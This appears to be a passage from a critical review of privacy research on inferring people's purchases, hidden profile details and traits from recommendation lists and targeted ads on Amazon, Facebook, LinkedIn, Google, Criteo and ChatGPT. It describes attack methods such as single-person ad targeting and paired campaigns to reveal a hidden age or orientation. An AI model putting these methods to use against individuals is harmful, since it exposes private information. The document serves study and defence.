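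To make up for this, they used machine learning to evaluate each possible inference. The model's inputs were how many lists a track had risen or fallen in, how far it had moved and from what position, how popular the known tracks were, and how similar those tracks were to one another. They trained the model on the other users in the experiment, whose public listening histories showed which inferences were correct. A real attacker could do the same with any public histories.

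The results were weak. The study gives detailed results for two of the listeners. For the first, the algorithm made 2,612 inferences at its loosest setting, and 557 (21.3%) were right. Stricter settings gave 27 correct out of 53, and then 7 out of 10. For the second, it made 210 correct inferences at 20.5% accuracy and 31 at 34.1%. At a setting where five of the nine listeners had at least 100 correct inferences each, accuracy was above 31% for only one of the five, and the lowest was just over 9%.

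Unlike the Hunch experiment, neither of these included a predictor for comparison. Listeners are likely to play tracks related to their favourites anyway, so if 21% of the inferences about a listener are right, some might be right only because the algorithm was choosing from music that suited the listener's taste. Comparing the algorithm with a predictor given the same lists would have shown how much the changes over time added to its accuracy.

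### Amazon

At the time, Amazon published a ranking of tens of thousands of "top reviewers" with links to their reviews. Calandrino and colleagues chose 999 consecutive reviewers from just below the top thousand. As auxiliary information, they used all the items these people had reviewed that Amazon's API made available. The average was between 120 and 126 items per person. The reviews were an imperfect record of Amazon purchases, since customers don't review everything they buy and can review things they bought elsewhere.

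The researchers concentrated on active customers, meaning those who had written a review in the six months before the experiment. There were 518 at the start, and others who posted reviews during the month brought the total to 539. Every day, the researchers downloaded the ten most closely related items for each item these customers had reviewed. The API returned at most ten, although Amazon's web pages showed 100 or more. The researchers expected an attacker who copied the full lists from the pages to make more inferences, and probably more accurate ones.

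**Sales rank**, an item's position in a popularity table for its category, provided a second clue. A lower number means better sales. Related-items lists do not show which of two items sold today, but sales rank can help identify it. Suppose the film *A* rises in the list for the book *B*. Ruth might own the book and have just bought the film, or the reverse. If the film's rank improves that day and the book's does not, the film is more likely to be the new purchase. The clue is strongest for items that rarely sell. According to the study, the two purchases have the same effect on the lists, but Calandrino's doctoral dissertation, *Control of Sensitive Data in Systems with Novel Functionality* (2012), says only that they may.

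In one month the algorithm made 290,182 inferences that a particular customer had bought a particular item. That is about 538 for every active customer, or 18 purchases a day, so the great majority must have been wrong. Only 787 of the inferences had at least five supporting items. A supporting item is one that the customer had reviewed and whose related-items list the inferred item had entered or moved up. These 787 inferences amount to about one and a half per customer, which is a plausible number of purchases for a month but does not show that the inferences were correct.

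Calandrino and colleagues could not calculate an accuracy rate because Amazon does not release purchase records. They considered making purchases as invented customers, but this would have cost too much, and the invented customers would not have resembled real ones. The best available check was whether a customer reviewed the inferred item within two months of the end of the data collection. A review makes the purchase likely, but a missing review is almost no evidence either way, because people leave many purchases unreviewed, including those that matter most for privacy.

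They describe three cases in which a review did follow, with the names changed:

| Customer | Inferred item | Change in related-items lists | Change in sales rank | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mr. Smith" | A gay-themed film | Entered the lists of five items he had reviewed | From just under 50,000 to under 20,000 | Within a month |
| "Ms. Brown" | An older R&B album | Entered two lists and rose in a third | From over 70,000 to under 15,000 | Within two months |
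| "Mr. Grant" | A fairly recent fantasy film | Entered one list and rose in two | From just under 35,000 to under 15,000 | Within a month |

In each case, the lists and the sales rank changed within about a day of each other. For Mr. Grant, the researchers also checked the sales ranks of the three supporting items and found no change suggesting that any of them had sold that day, which makes it more likely that the film was the new purchase.

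The cases show that the method can identify a purchase that a customer later makes public, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so reliably. The study does not report how many of the 787 better-supported inferences reviews later confirmed. It names only three supporting items each for Ms. Brown and Mr. Grant, so unless there were others, these two cases came from the remaining 289,395 inferences. With that many inferences about items related to what frequent reviewers already like, some would probably be followed by reviews even if the lists revealed nothing about individual customers.

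An interest shared with other customers could explain each case about as well as a trace left by the customer's own purchase, since all three customers had a record of reviewing the kind of item that the algorithm inferred. Suppose the shop cuts the price of a fantasy film. Several fans buy it on the same day, its sales rank improves, and it rises in the lists for other fantasy titles. Mr. Grant, who likes fantasy films, also notices the offer, buys the film a week later and reviews it. The algorithm would have named the right film, even though his purchase did not cause the changes in the lists.

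The researchers could have separated the explanations by matching each customer with another reviewer of similar taste for whom the lists showed no such pattern. If the customers later reviewed the inferred items much more often than their matches did, the changes in the lists must have carried information about individuals. The study reports no such comparison for Amazon. Its evidence that changes over time reveal more than taste does comes from Hunch and from a simulation on Netflix ratings in which the researchers knew the right answers.

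In the Amazon cases, the algorithm was meant to detect a purchase that had already happened, and the later review was used only to check the inference. Some early readers took the cases for forecasts instead. Kent Anderson, writing at The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, suggested that an outsider could have predicted what the three people would buy later. Without a comparison group, the three cases can't rule out his reading.

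### Whether the recommendations alone were enough

Wang and colleagues' word "solely" does not accurately describe this experiment. The attacker began with about 120 items each person had reviewed under a public profile and also used sales ranks, which are not recommendations.

The observer in the Amazon experiment followed changes in the shop's public pages and did not see what Amazon recommended to the target, whereas the observer in the bandit papers sees the items that the system chooses for its users. Both show how private behaviour can leak through a system's output, but neither can serve as an example of the other.

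The people in the experiment were also unusually easy to study. Top reviewers reveal far more publicly than most customers, and they later review enough of their purchases for researchers to check some of the inferences. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about customers who rarely write reviews.

Calandrino and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming the sites had serious flaws or, in most cases, that the sites should do anything differently. Outside Hunch, the attacks had worked on only a small proportion of users. The researchers also concluded that people on larger sites are much safer, because each statistic combines more users. The way similarity scores are calculated supports this, but the four experiments alone can't prove it. Hunch was smaller than Amazon and also published exact numbers for every pair of answers, and either difference could explain its stronger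 results.

### Amazon's lists and interfaces since 2011

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a live site's related-items lists, and Amazon does not appear to have responded to it publicly. Later research has gone in other directions. For example, *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys work on membership inference, which is a different problem from finding out what a person recently bought.

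Other work infers traits from the purchases themselves. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) used purchase records and survey answers that 4,248 American customers had contributed. Simple models predicted gender with an AUC above 0.9 and diabetes status with an AUC above 0.8. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with a trait than to a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

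The researchers had the purchase histories and did not need to infer them, so this was not a test of the 2011 attack. It does show why a list of apparently harmless purchases can be sensitive. An attacker who had inferred a handful of items would have much less data than these models did, and some of those items would be wrong.

Calandrino and colleagues obtained related items and sales ranks through Amazon's API. A later version, described in Amazon's *Operations and Resources*, let software look up products, search for them, and retrieve their variations and categories, but had no operation for related items. Amazon scheduled that version for retirement on 30 April 2026, and requests to it now return an error, according to Amazon's *PAAPIv5 Deprecation*.

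Its replacement is the Creators API. The operations described in Amazon's *Welcome to Creators API* also cover products, variations and categories, but not lists of related items. To use the API, a person must belong to Amazon's affiliate programme, which pays members for sending customers to the shop, and must have made at least ten qualifying sales in the past 30 days. In 2011, by contrast, the researchers could download ten related items for each of tens of thousands of products every day.

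An attacker could still collect the lists from the web pages, as researchers did with "Other customers also bought" suggestions on Amazon's French site. This takes more effort than using an API, and a shop may notice or block a program that loads thousands of pages a day. But an attacker interested in one person needs only the pages for the items he knows she has. If he knows of 120 items, a simple script and some patience would be enough to collect the 120 pages each day.

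It is unclear what he would learn from them. The 2011 experiment depended on lists that changed soon after a purchase and that visibly responded to purchases of obscure items. No published experiment seems to have measured how much a single purchase changes one of Amazon's lists today, or how long the change takes to appear.

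## Experiments on Facebook's advertising system

In *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, Korolova (2011) describes placing ads on Facebook in 2010 to find out information users had hidden in their profiles. She reports that her answers were correct in both cases she describes, so her experiment is easier to interpret than the one on Amazon.

An advertiser on Facebook could target people by location, age, sex, relationship status, college, employer, interests, and whether they had said they were interested in men or women. Facebook compared these criteria with the whole profile, including details that a user had made visible only to her friends or only to herself, although company executives had promised that advertisers would not get users' personal information. Facebook updated the advertiser's campaign report almost in real time, and the report included how many different people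 accounted for the impressions and clicks.

### Inference from impressions

Suppose Ruth has entered her relationship status on Facebook but hidden it, and an advertiser wants to know whether she is single or married. He first looks for targeting criteria that fit only Ruth, such as her employer combined with her college. He then sets up two campaigns with the same ad and criteria, except that one targets single people and the other married people. If only the campaign for married people receives an impression, she has entered "married". She does not have to click on the ad or even notice it.

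The method works only if the criteria fit only one person and Facebook shows the ad only to people who meet them. Ruth also has to use Facebook while the campaigns are running, and Facebook has to treat the campaigns equally. Korolova recommends a high bid so that the ad wins its auctions.

An impression is strong evidence under these conditions, but the lack of one is weak evidence, because Ruth may not have logged in or a rival ad may have outbid this one. Running a campaign for every plausible answer therefore helps. If none of them receives an impression, the attacker knows that something went wrong and does not rule out any answer.

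### A hidden age and a hidden orientation

In the first case, the target was a friend of Korolova who had made her birthday visible only to herself. The friend was the only person at her small workplace who had attended her college. Korolova ran identical ads for women with that employer and that college, changing only the target age, from 33 to 37. Only the ad for 35-year-olds received impressions, and the friend was 35. The experiment cost a few cents. Without a rough idea of the friend's age, Korolova could have started with "under 30" and "over 30" and kept halving the range. Six rounds would be enough to find one age among 64.

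The second target was a woman who was not Korolova's friend on Facebook. Her profile listed her as interested in women, but only her friends could see this. Korolova targeted ads using the woman's sex, age, location and a fairly obscure interest that the woman had listed publicly. Korolova ran one campaign for people interested in women and another for people interested in men, and correctly inferred the woman's interest from the impressions.

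Two cases are too few to estimate how often the method would succeed. But they show that Facebook was using hidden details to match ads, since otherwise there would have been no reason for the results to favour the right age and orientation. Korolova ran more than 30 campaigns in all, for less than $10, including some only to learn how the system worked. For example, she found that choosing people by city was unreliable and switched to states.

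She ran only three kinds of experiment: those on fake accounts or people who had consented, those on Facebook employees who worked on advertising, and those that looked for information she did not plan to store, disclose or use. The last kind does not require consent. She does not say which kind the second case was.

The same method could reveal a person's relationship status, religion or politics. It could also reveal when the person was on Facebook, which no profile shows. If an ad that only Ruth can receive gets an impression on Tuesday afternoon, she was on Facebook then. Korolova points out that this could matter in a custody dispute, and mentions a father who used evidence that the mother was on Facebook when she was supposed to be at events with their children.

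### Inference from clicks

Korolova's second attack tries to infer things the target has never told Facebook. The attacker shows an ad about a sensitive subject to one person and checks whether that person clicks. A colleague's response to an ad for confidential marriage counselling, for example, might suggest whether his marriage is in trouble. Korolova tested the idea with harmless questions, such as whether a particular person was hiring for his team.

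This attack gets its information from the target's reaction, not from the system's output alone. Its conclusion is also less certain than the first attack's. The colleague might click out of curiosity or because the ad seems oddly well timed, whereas an impression in the first attack depends only on the profile and on whether the person was online.

### How an advertiser differs from someone reading recommendations

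Wang and colleagues' claim about learning "solely" from the recommendation sequence fits Facebook even less well than Amazon. Korolova carried out an active attack in which she wrote the ad, decided who could receive it, and read how many times Facebook had shown it. She did not see any sequence of recommendations, and she started with facts about each target.

The private information was also different, because the targets on Facebook had typed it in themselves. It would have leaked even if the software had never learned anything from clicks. The mathematical results on bandit algorithms therefore can't be used to judge how well Korolova's method works.

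An advertiser also has an advantage over an onlooker, because the advertiser wrote the targeting criteria and does not have to guess why Facebook chose the ad.

### Facebook's minimum audience

Korolova told Facebook about her findings on 13 July 2010, and the company changed its system on 20 July. Facebook began suggesting a broader audience when an advertiser set up a campaign that would reach no more than about 20 people. Korolova calls this a soft threshold. She welcomed the change but thought a determined attacker could get around it, although she did not test this.

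Her main objection to a minimum audience size was that some of the accounts in a small audience may belong to the attacker. He knows what those accounts have seen, so he can subtract them from the total and is left with the target. The minimum does even less against the second attack, because an ad can go to hundreds of people and still interest only one of them, for instance if it mentions that person's name.

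She preferred a different solution, in which Facebook would match ads using only the details that users had made public. A match would then reveal only what the advertiser could already read in the user's profile. But ads would be less precisely targeted, and Facebook would have a reason to push users to make more of their information public. She also considered adding random noise to advertisers' reports, but expected advertisers to object to paying for inexact numbers. She knew of no complete protection against inference from clicks, other than never clicking on an ad.

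### New tools, old problem

Facebook later introduced Custom Audiences, which let an advertiser upload a list of email addresses or phone numbers and show ads to the people on it. In *Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2018), Faizullabhoy and Korolova reported three weaknesses in Custom Audiences and related tools.

The most serious flaw was in Audience Insights, a page of statistics about an audience, which could be a single person. The researchers could apply filters from more than 2,000 categories, such as "lives with housemates", and part of the page disappeared if the person did not fit. They tested this on volunteers and inferred their income, home value, relationship status and travel habits with high accuracy, and their ages to within a year. The page did not reveal sexual orientation or life events for such small audiences.

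This attack was worse than the 2010 one. It cost nothing, because the researchers did not have to show anyone an ad, and it revealed Facebook's own guesses about people as well as what they had entered. Even if a woman had never told Facebook her income, the attack could reveal Facebook's guess at it. Facebook asked for video proof within four days, then restricted the page to audiences of at least 20 and paid the researchers $2,000.

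The other two weaknesses concerned who receives an ad. A Custom Audience had to contain at least 20 people, but Facebook counted people who would never see the ad, such as inactive users, so an advertiser could still target a single person. Advertisers could not choose an area with a radius of less than a mile, but the researchers delivered ads to places only a few hundred feet wide by combining areas to include and exclude. Facebook replied that the first weakness was "working as designed" and closed the report on the second. Faizullabhoy and Korolova had recommended a minimum audience of 500 to 1,000 people and stricter rules about who counts towards it.

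### Reaching one person through her interests

To target someone with an uploaded list, an advertiser needs their email address or phone number. In *Unique on Facebook*, González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues (2021) asked whether an advertiser could use interests instead. Facebook assigns users interests such as "Italian food" based on their activity on Facebook and elsewhere, and advertisers can combine up to 25 of them.

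Researchers used the interest lists of 2,390 volunteers to estimate how many interests it takes to single out one Facebook user. The volunteers had a median of 426 interests each. For each volunteer, the researchers checked Facebook's advertising tool to see how many of about 1.5 billion users shared one of the interests, then two at once, and so on. The tool never reported fewer than 20 people, so they fitted a curve to the larger numbers and extended it down to one. They estimated that a person's four rarest interests, or 22 chosen at random from the person's list, have a 90% probability of identifying that person uniquely.

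The researchers then tested the estimate in late 2020 with 21 real campaigns aimed at three members of their own team. Each campaign used a random selection of the target's interests and was open to Facebook users anywhere in the world.

| Interests in the campaign | Campaigns that reached only the target | People reached by each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 3 | 9,824 to 89,328 |
| 7 | 0 of 3 | 1,843 to 2,992 |
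| 9 | 0 of 3 | 743 to 1,152 |
| 12 | 1 of 3 | 152 and 201 |
| 18 | 2 of 3 | 92 |
| 20 | 3 of 3 | None |
| 22 | 3 of 3 | None |

The nine successful campaigns cost a total of €0.12. Facebook's limit of about 20 people, introduced after Korolova's report, did not stop them. Facebook warned the researchers that one audience was too narrow, but the warning disappeared when they replaced one interest. A few days after the experiment, the company closed their advertising account without giving a reason, so they could not tell whether the experiment was the cause.

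The study shows that an advertiser could still reach one chosen person ten years after Facebook's change. It does not show that the advertiser could still learn that person's age, because the researchers did not repeat Korolova's step of adding a private detail and comparing the results. An outsider would also have to know or guess around 20 of the interests on the target's list, which Facebook shows only to the target.

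Missing impressions are hard to interpret because an ad can take a long time to reach someone who matches its targeting. The first researcher received the ad with 20 interests after 47 minutes, but the ad with 22 interests took 28 hours and 40 minutes of running time. Both campaigns matched only him and ran at the same time. An attacker who compared the two reports after a day would have wrongly concluded that he matched one and not the other.

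In *Analysis and Implementation of Nanotargeting on LinkedIn Based on Publicly Available Non-PII*, Merino, González-Cabañas and colleagues (2023) studied "nanotargeting", their word for reaching exactly one person with an ad. On LinkedIn, a social network for professionals, any member can read another member's location and skills, and advertisers can use both as criteria, so they don't have to guess them. The researchers estimated that a location and 13 random skills, or five rare ones, would single out a member with a probability of 75%. They again aimed ads at three of themselves, and every campaign with at least 13 skills reached only its target.

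LinkedIn had a stated minimum of 300 people, but a bug let the researchers get past it. They reported the bug in April 2023. LinkedIn closed the report, saying it was not a vulnerability, but had fixed the bug by November.

### Removing sensitive criteria

A platform can also limit the criteria advertisers may use to target people. In January 2022, Facebook removed targeting options that referred to causes, organisations or public figures connected with health, race or ethnicity, political affiliation, religion or sexual orientation. It removed more in March 2024. An advertiser can test for a private fact by running two campaigns that differ only in whether they target it, so removing sensitive criteria reduces the number of facts that can be tested this way.

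Advertisers can still use proxies, permitted criteria that correlate with forbidden ones. Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, measured how good these proxies are. Using voter records from seven Southern US states, they uploaded separate lists of Republicans, Democrats, and white, Black and Hispanic voters, with two million people in each. Facebook's planning tool then estimated how many people on each list had a given interest. For example, it estimated that 12.3% of the Republicans and 5.2% of the Democrats had an interest in the musician Ted Nugent.

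An interest's skew is the difference between the two percentages divided by their sum, which is 0.40 here. Among equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, about 70% of the people with this interest would be Republicans. Some proxies were much stronger. The Shade Room, a media company with a mainly Black audience, had a skew of 0.88 towards Black voters. In a group with equal numbers of Black and white people, 94% of those with the interest would be Black, but with seven white people for every Black person, the figure would fall to about 69%.

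The researchers found no perfect proxies, but political advertisers used the imperfect ones heavily before the 2022 midterm elections. For instance, they spent about $3 million on ads that excluded people interested in Ted Nugent. An imperfect proxy is good enough for an advertiser who wants to reach mostly Republicans and can accept an audience that is 30% Democrats.

Errors matter to someone trying to learn about one person. If an ad whose targeting matches only Ruth is shown when that targeting includes an interest in Ted Nugent, the attacker knows that Facebook has assigned her that interest. If he had no prior idea of her politics, guessing them from the interest would still leave a 30% chance of being wrong. Facebook may also have assigned her the wrong interest. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that Facebook linked the 1985 film *The Breakfast Club* mostly with Black users, probably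 because it had confused the film with a radio show of the same name.

Removing sensitive options therefore protects individuals from this kind of inference better than it protects groups from discrimination. It would make Korolova's second case much harder to repeat but would not affect the first, because Meta, which owns Facebook, still lets advertisers target people by age.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

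The minimum sizes for uploaded lists have changed a good deal since 2018, and not always upwards:

| Company | Minimum in 2018 | Latest minimum found |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 20 | 100 |
| Google | 1,000 | 100 |
| LinkedIn | 300 | 300 |
| ChatGPT | No ads | 25,000 |

The recent figures for Facebook and LinkedIn come from *What is the minimum audience upload limit?*, a help page by the marketing software company Metadata.io, updated in March 2026. According to the page, Facebook reports the size of any audience below 1,000 only as "less than 1,000" but still lets advertisers use it. Google had the highest minimum of the four companies that Faizullabhoy and Korolova compared, but it has since cut that minimum to 100 active users, according to Search Engine Land's *Google lowers audience size limits across Ads*. Google also cut the minimum for its audience statistics from 1,000 to 100.

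Meta's *Custom Audience*, a guide for software developers updated in December 2025, gives the size of an audience as a range, such as 4,900 to 5,100. The range makes it hard to tell whether one more person has joined, but it applies to the audience, not to the impressions in a campaign report. Since September 2025, Meta has also blocked audiences that suggest a person's health condition or finances. Meta checks an audience's name, description and rules for such signs, so it is unlikely to catch a list that is merely too narrow.

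Another change unintentionally weakens Korolova's method. Meta's *Advantage custom audience* describes a setting, on by default for many campaigns, that lets Facebook show an ad to people outside the advertiser's list. With this setting on, an impression no longer proves that the target met the criteria, but advertisers can turn it off. Nobody appears to have published a test of Korolova's first attack on Meta's current system, so it is unclear whether these rules would stop it.

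### Ads that show who responded

The most recent live test is closer to her second attack. In *Reckless Designs and Broken Promises*, Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues (2026) ran an ad on TikTok in December 2025 and on Facebook and Instagram in January 2026 to find out whether the advertiser could see who had commented on it or reacted with a "like".

On Facebook, they could see the names and photos of all four people who reacted. On Instagram, they could identify 10 of the 11 people who commented and 8 of the 14 who reacted, including some with private accounts. On TikTok, they could see both people who commented but not the one who liked the ad.

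The researchers had targeted the broadest audience they could, adults in the United States, so they learned nothing sensitive about anyone. But an advertiser who had targeted a certain income bracket could reasonably assume that those who responded belonged to it. Requiring a minimum audience size does not prevent this, because even if an ad reaches 17,000 people, each person who responds identifies herself. She also does not know which criteria she is confirming.

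*Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (Li, 2026) simulated how much an advertiser could learn by doing this repeatedly. The main version exposed 8,000 artificial users to 160 campaigns, and the advertiser saw about one response per user on average. The advertiser could then predict an interest in health with an AUC of about 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5. That is a weak result for so many campaigns, and it depends on assumptions about how often people respond.

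When the simulated platform reported only totals, the AUC fell to 0.5. This was inevitable because the simulated attack needed to know who had responded. Korolova's first attack, however, used only totals, so a platform that hides names also needs a minimum audience size that advertisers cannot get around.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with adult users in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*. At first only large advertisers could afford them. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* reported that the company has since opened its self-serve tool to US businesses of all sizes and dropped a $50,000 minimum spend.

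Reaching one person through OpenAI's advertising tool should be much harder than it was on Facebook. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, an uploaded list must match at least 25,000 users. The minimum applies again after the advertiser excludes people, which blocks the simplest way to narrow a large list to a small one. The tool does not show the advertiser which people matched.

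Advertisers can also supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where an ad might be relevant. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that these hints guide the system but are not exact keywords and do not guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation. An impression is therefore poor evidence of what a user was discussing. Even if an ad appeared only in conversations about a rare disease, the advertiser would learn that someone had asked about the disease, but not who it was.

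Like Facebook in 2010, ChatGPT updates advertisers' counts of impressions and clicks frequently, about every 15 minutes. An advertiser who found a way to isolate one person could therefore quickly see when she was using ChatGPT. No published experiment seems to have tested whether this is possible.

Existing privacy studies of chatbots examine tracking by outside companies, which get information from the chatbot website itself rather than inferring it from ads. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that this tracking is widespread and can expose prompts, conversation titles, names and email addresses. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes how a tracker that receives both a conversation title and an email address can link a person to the subject of her conversation.

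## What the ads and suggestions shown to one person reveal to an onlooker

Unlike an advertiser, an onlooker has to guess why an ad appeared. He can infer little about a person from one ad on her screen, but he may be able to infer a good deal from several dozen.

The onlooker also most closely matches the adversary Wang and colleagues describe, who learns "solely" from what a system shows. Designers cannot completely prevent him from learning Ruth's tastes, because a list that revealed nothing about them would be no use to her.

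### Rebuilding an interest profile from Google's ads

*Betrayed by Your Ads!*, a 2012 study by Castelluccia, Kaafar and Tran, tested how much of a person's Google advertising profile an eavesdropper could reconstruct from the ads that person was shown. Google used a cookie to recognise each browser and assigned it interest categories based on the sites it visited. The categories ranged from broad ones, such as "Travel", to narrower ones within them, such as "Hotels & Accommodations". One profile included job listings, dating and adoption. A settings page listed each browser's categories, so the researchers could check their results.

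The method first discards ads that carry no information about the person. It removes contextual ads, which share a category with the page around them, like a car ad on a motoring site. To find generic ads, the researchers requested each page ten times, using invented profiles with no interests in common, and removed the ads that appeared regardless of the profile. About 30% of the ads remained. The researchers then looked up the categories Google assigned to the page each remaining ad linked to, and used these categories as the reconstructed profile.

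Forty volunteers supplied lists of the websites they had visited over two days. The researchers visited these sites themselves, so the ads in the experiment were not the ones the volunteers had seen. For each list, they loaded each of the first 30 sites 15 times, which created profiles with an average of about seven broad categories and 18 exact ones. They then visited 10 or 15 further sites once each and collected the ads.

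In the "hotspot" scenario, the further sites came from the same volunteer's list, as if she were browsing for pleasure on a café's open Wi-Fi. In the "workplace" scenario, they covered a subject outside her profile, as if she followed her own interests at home and visited only work-related sites at the office. The table gives the results for broad categories after 15 sites. Precision is the share of inferred categories that were correct, and recall is the share of real categories that the method found.

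| What the observer used | Hotspot: precision | Hotspot: recall | Workplace: precision | Workplace: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited sites only | 76% | 61% | 14% | 9% |
| Ads only | 82% | 40% | 79% | 58% |
| Both | 79% | 81% | 56% | 60% |

Applied to an average profile, the workplace result means that an observer who saw around 17 targeted ads would name about five broad interest categories and get four right. He could infer almost nothing from the sites alone. An employer could therefore learn about interests that a worker had pursued only at home, if she used the same browser in both places. The browser had to be the same because Google attached the profile to its cookie.

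In the hotspot scenario, the sites already revealed a lot, but the ads revealed categories that the sites did not. The ads alone revealed fewer categories than in the workplace scenario, probably because the method discards ads that match the page. When someone browses according to her interests, those ads often match her profile too.

The results were much worse for exact categories. In the workplace scenario, precision fell to 13% and recall to 12%, so for an average profile the method would name about 16 categories and get two right. An observer could be fairly confident that Ruth was interested in travel, but not that she was looking for a hire car. Castelluccia and colleagues argue that even a few correct categories can do harm. Their method recovered the dating category from the profile that included it.

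The 79% is also hard to apply to ordinary users because loading each site 15 times probably produced a clearer profile than two days of normal browsing would. The study does not report how well an observer would have done by guessing the most popular categories for everyone. If nearly every profile contained "Arts & Entertainment", for example, the observer could have got that category right without seeing any ads.

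The experiment also measured agreement with Google's profile, which may be wrong about the person. For example, Google may list baby names as an interest of a novelist who looked up names for a character, and an onlooker who reconstructed her profile perfectly would make the same mistake.

### What encryption changed

The eavesdropper in the 2012 study read ads as they travelled across a network. This was possible because Google then offered no way to send ads over an encrypted connection, even to encrypted websites. Castelluccia and colleagues suggested encrypting ads but thought it might be too costly or impractical.

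Websites and advertising networks now normally encrypt their traffic. A stranger on the same Wi-Fi may still be able to tell which sites Ruth's laptop contacts, but he can't read the ads on them. He could still learn a lot from the sites in the hotspot scenario, but very little in the workplace scenario, so encryption would stop most of the leak there.

Encryption protects an ad only on its way to the browser, which has to decrypt the ad to display it. It therefore doesn't hide the ad from somebody looking at Ruth's screen, an employer whose software records what appears on a company laptop, or a browser extension with permission to read web pages.

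### Ads for things a person has already looked at

Castelluccia and colleagues left out retargeted ads, which show a product or service the person has already viewed. They expected these ads to reveal more about the person. Someone who has searched for a hotel in Vigo may see ads for hotels there for days, and an onlooker learns her destination as well as her interest in travel.

*Cart-ology* (Oh, Kanich and colleagues, 2022) showed that a stranger could receive such ads without going near the target's screen. Advertising networks try to recognise a person across her phone, laptop and work computer, often by the email address she gives to shops. The study found that an outsider who knew only that address could make Criteo, the largest independent retargeting network, treat his browser as one of her devices and show him ads meant for her.

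He still had to separate her ads from the ones he would have received anyway. The researchers did this by comparing the linked browser with browsers unconnected to the target and looking for shops and products that appeared much more often in the linked one. In one test, the shop that a simulated target had visited and the product she had viewed both stood out after about 15 hours. Ads from a hotel site and a property site led to the places she had looked at and revealed search details such as the number of guests.

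The targets were simulated and had looked at only a few things. Oh and colleagues expected the method to be less accurate for someone with several items in her shopping basket, because the shop would divide its advertising among those items. Some experiments also missed part of the target's activity. Criteo acknowledged the attack but, as far as the researchers knew, had not fixed the problem by publication.

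Unlike the 2012 eavesdropper, this observer carries out an active attack and needs the target's email address. The attacker can also influence which ads the target sees. When the researchers put an item in the attacker's own basket at a shop the target had visited, the target began to see ads for it. A real attacker could use this to embarrass or blackmail somebody, and anyone who saw the target's screen would draw the wrong conclusion about what she had been shopping for.

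### Inferring personal details from Facebook ads

In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) compared inferences drawn from ads that real people had received with what those people said about themselves. The ads came from the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project whose volunteers installed a browser plugin that recorded the ads in their Facebook feeds between 2021 and 2023. They also answered a questionnaire about their age, gender, income, education, employment and preferred political party.

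After removing people with too few records, the researchers had 435,314 ad impressions from 891 users. They divided these into 63,864 sessions, starting a new one whenever more than 389 seconds passed between ads. On average, a session contained about seven ads and a user had about 70 sessions.

A language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, analysed the ads in three steps. It first briefly described each ad and listed the brands and subjects in it. It then read the descriptions for one session, guessed the six personal details, and summarised its reasons. Finally, it read all of a user's summaries in order and guessed the details again. The researchers did not train it for the task. Human checkers judged 99 of 100 sample descriptions correct; the other mentioned a white cloth that was not in the picture.

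The next table compares the final guesses with two simple strategies that ignore the ads. The first, from Chen and colleagues, is to always guess the largest group in the Australian population. The second is to always guess the largest group among the volunteers, and its accuracy follows from their questionnaire answers. Ranges for the model cover runs with and without a prompt about Australian culture.

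| Detail (number of options) | Language model | Largest group in the population | Largest group among the volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 75–76% | 36% | 64% |
| Age (7) | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| Employment (3) | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| Education (3) | 44–45% | 22% | 42% |
| Political party (5) | 40–42% | 3% | 37% |
| Income (12) | 9% | 9% | 16% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the population, which is fair in one respect, because an attacker would not know the make-up of their sample. But the volunteers were so unlike other Australians that this baseline was sometimes very easy to beat. For party preference, the baseline was right only for the 3% of volunteers who preferred the Liberal–National Coalition. The volunteers' own largest groups are a better baseline for measuring how much information the ads contained.

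By that standard, the ads revealed a lot about age and gender. The model's age guesses were off by an average of 0.85 of a bracket, and most brackets covered ten years. Always guessing 45–54 would have been off by an average of about 1.6 brackets. The gains for employment, education and party were only a few percentage points, and for income the model did worse than always guessing the volunteers' most common bracket.

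Accuracy alone slightly understates how well the model predicted party, because always answering "Labor" is right fairly often without telling people apart. On macro F1, a score that gives each party equal weight, the model got 24–26%, while always answering "Labor" would get about 11%. The ads therefore contained some political information, but an onlooker who relied on the model's guess about one person's party would still be wrong about six times in ten.

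The study's single-session results only weakly support its further claim that a short period of observation is enough for useful profiling. The model identified gender correctly in 59% of sessions, but 64% of the volunteers were men, so always guessing "male" would have done better. Its average error for age was 1.64 brackets, about the same as always guessing 45–54. (Both comparisons assume that volunteers of different genders and ages contributed similar numbers of sessions.) Most of the useful information appeared only when the model combined many sessions.

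Shuffling the ads within a session made almost no difference to the single-session guesses. An observer therefore mainly needs to know which ads appeared, and could guess almost as well from undated screenshots as from a complete log.

### Comparison with human judges

Six people also tried to guess the details for 100 of the sessions. They looked at the pictures of the ads, while the language models read the written descriptions. The researchers tested six models, and the table shows the one used in the main experiment and two stronger ones:

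| Detail | People (average) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74% | 60% | 76% | 75% |
| Age | 22% | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Employment | 38% | 51% | 51% | 53% |
| Education | 34% | 47% | 46% | 51% |
| Political party | 25% | 32% | 25% | 31% |
| Income | 8.5% | 6% | 11% | 8% |

The models were clearly better than people at guessing employment and education. For party, both the people and the models were less accurate than always answering "Labor", which should be right 37% of the time in a sample with the same make-up as the volunteers. Doing better than the human judges therefore doesn't prove that a model could tell how somebody votes from one session. With only 100 sessions, a difference of a few percentage points could also be due to chance.

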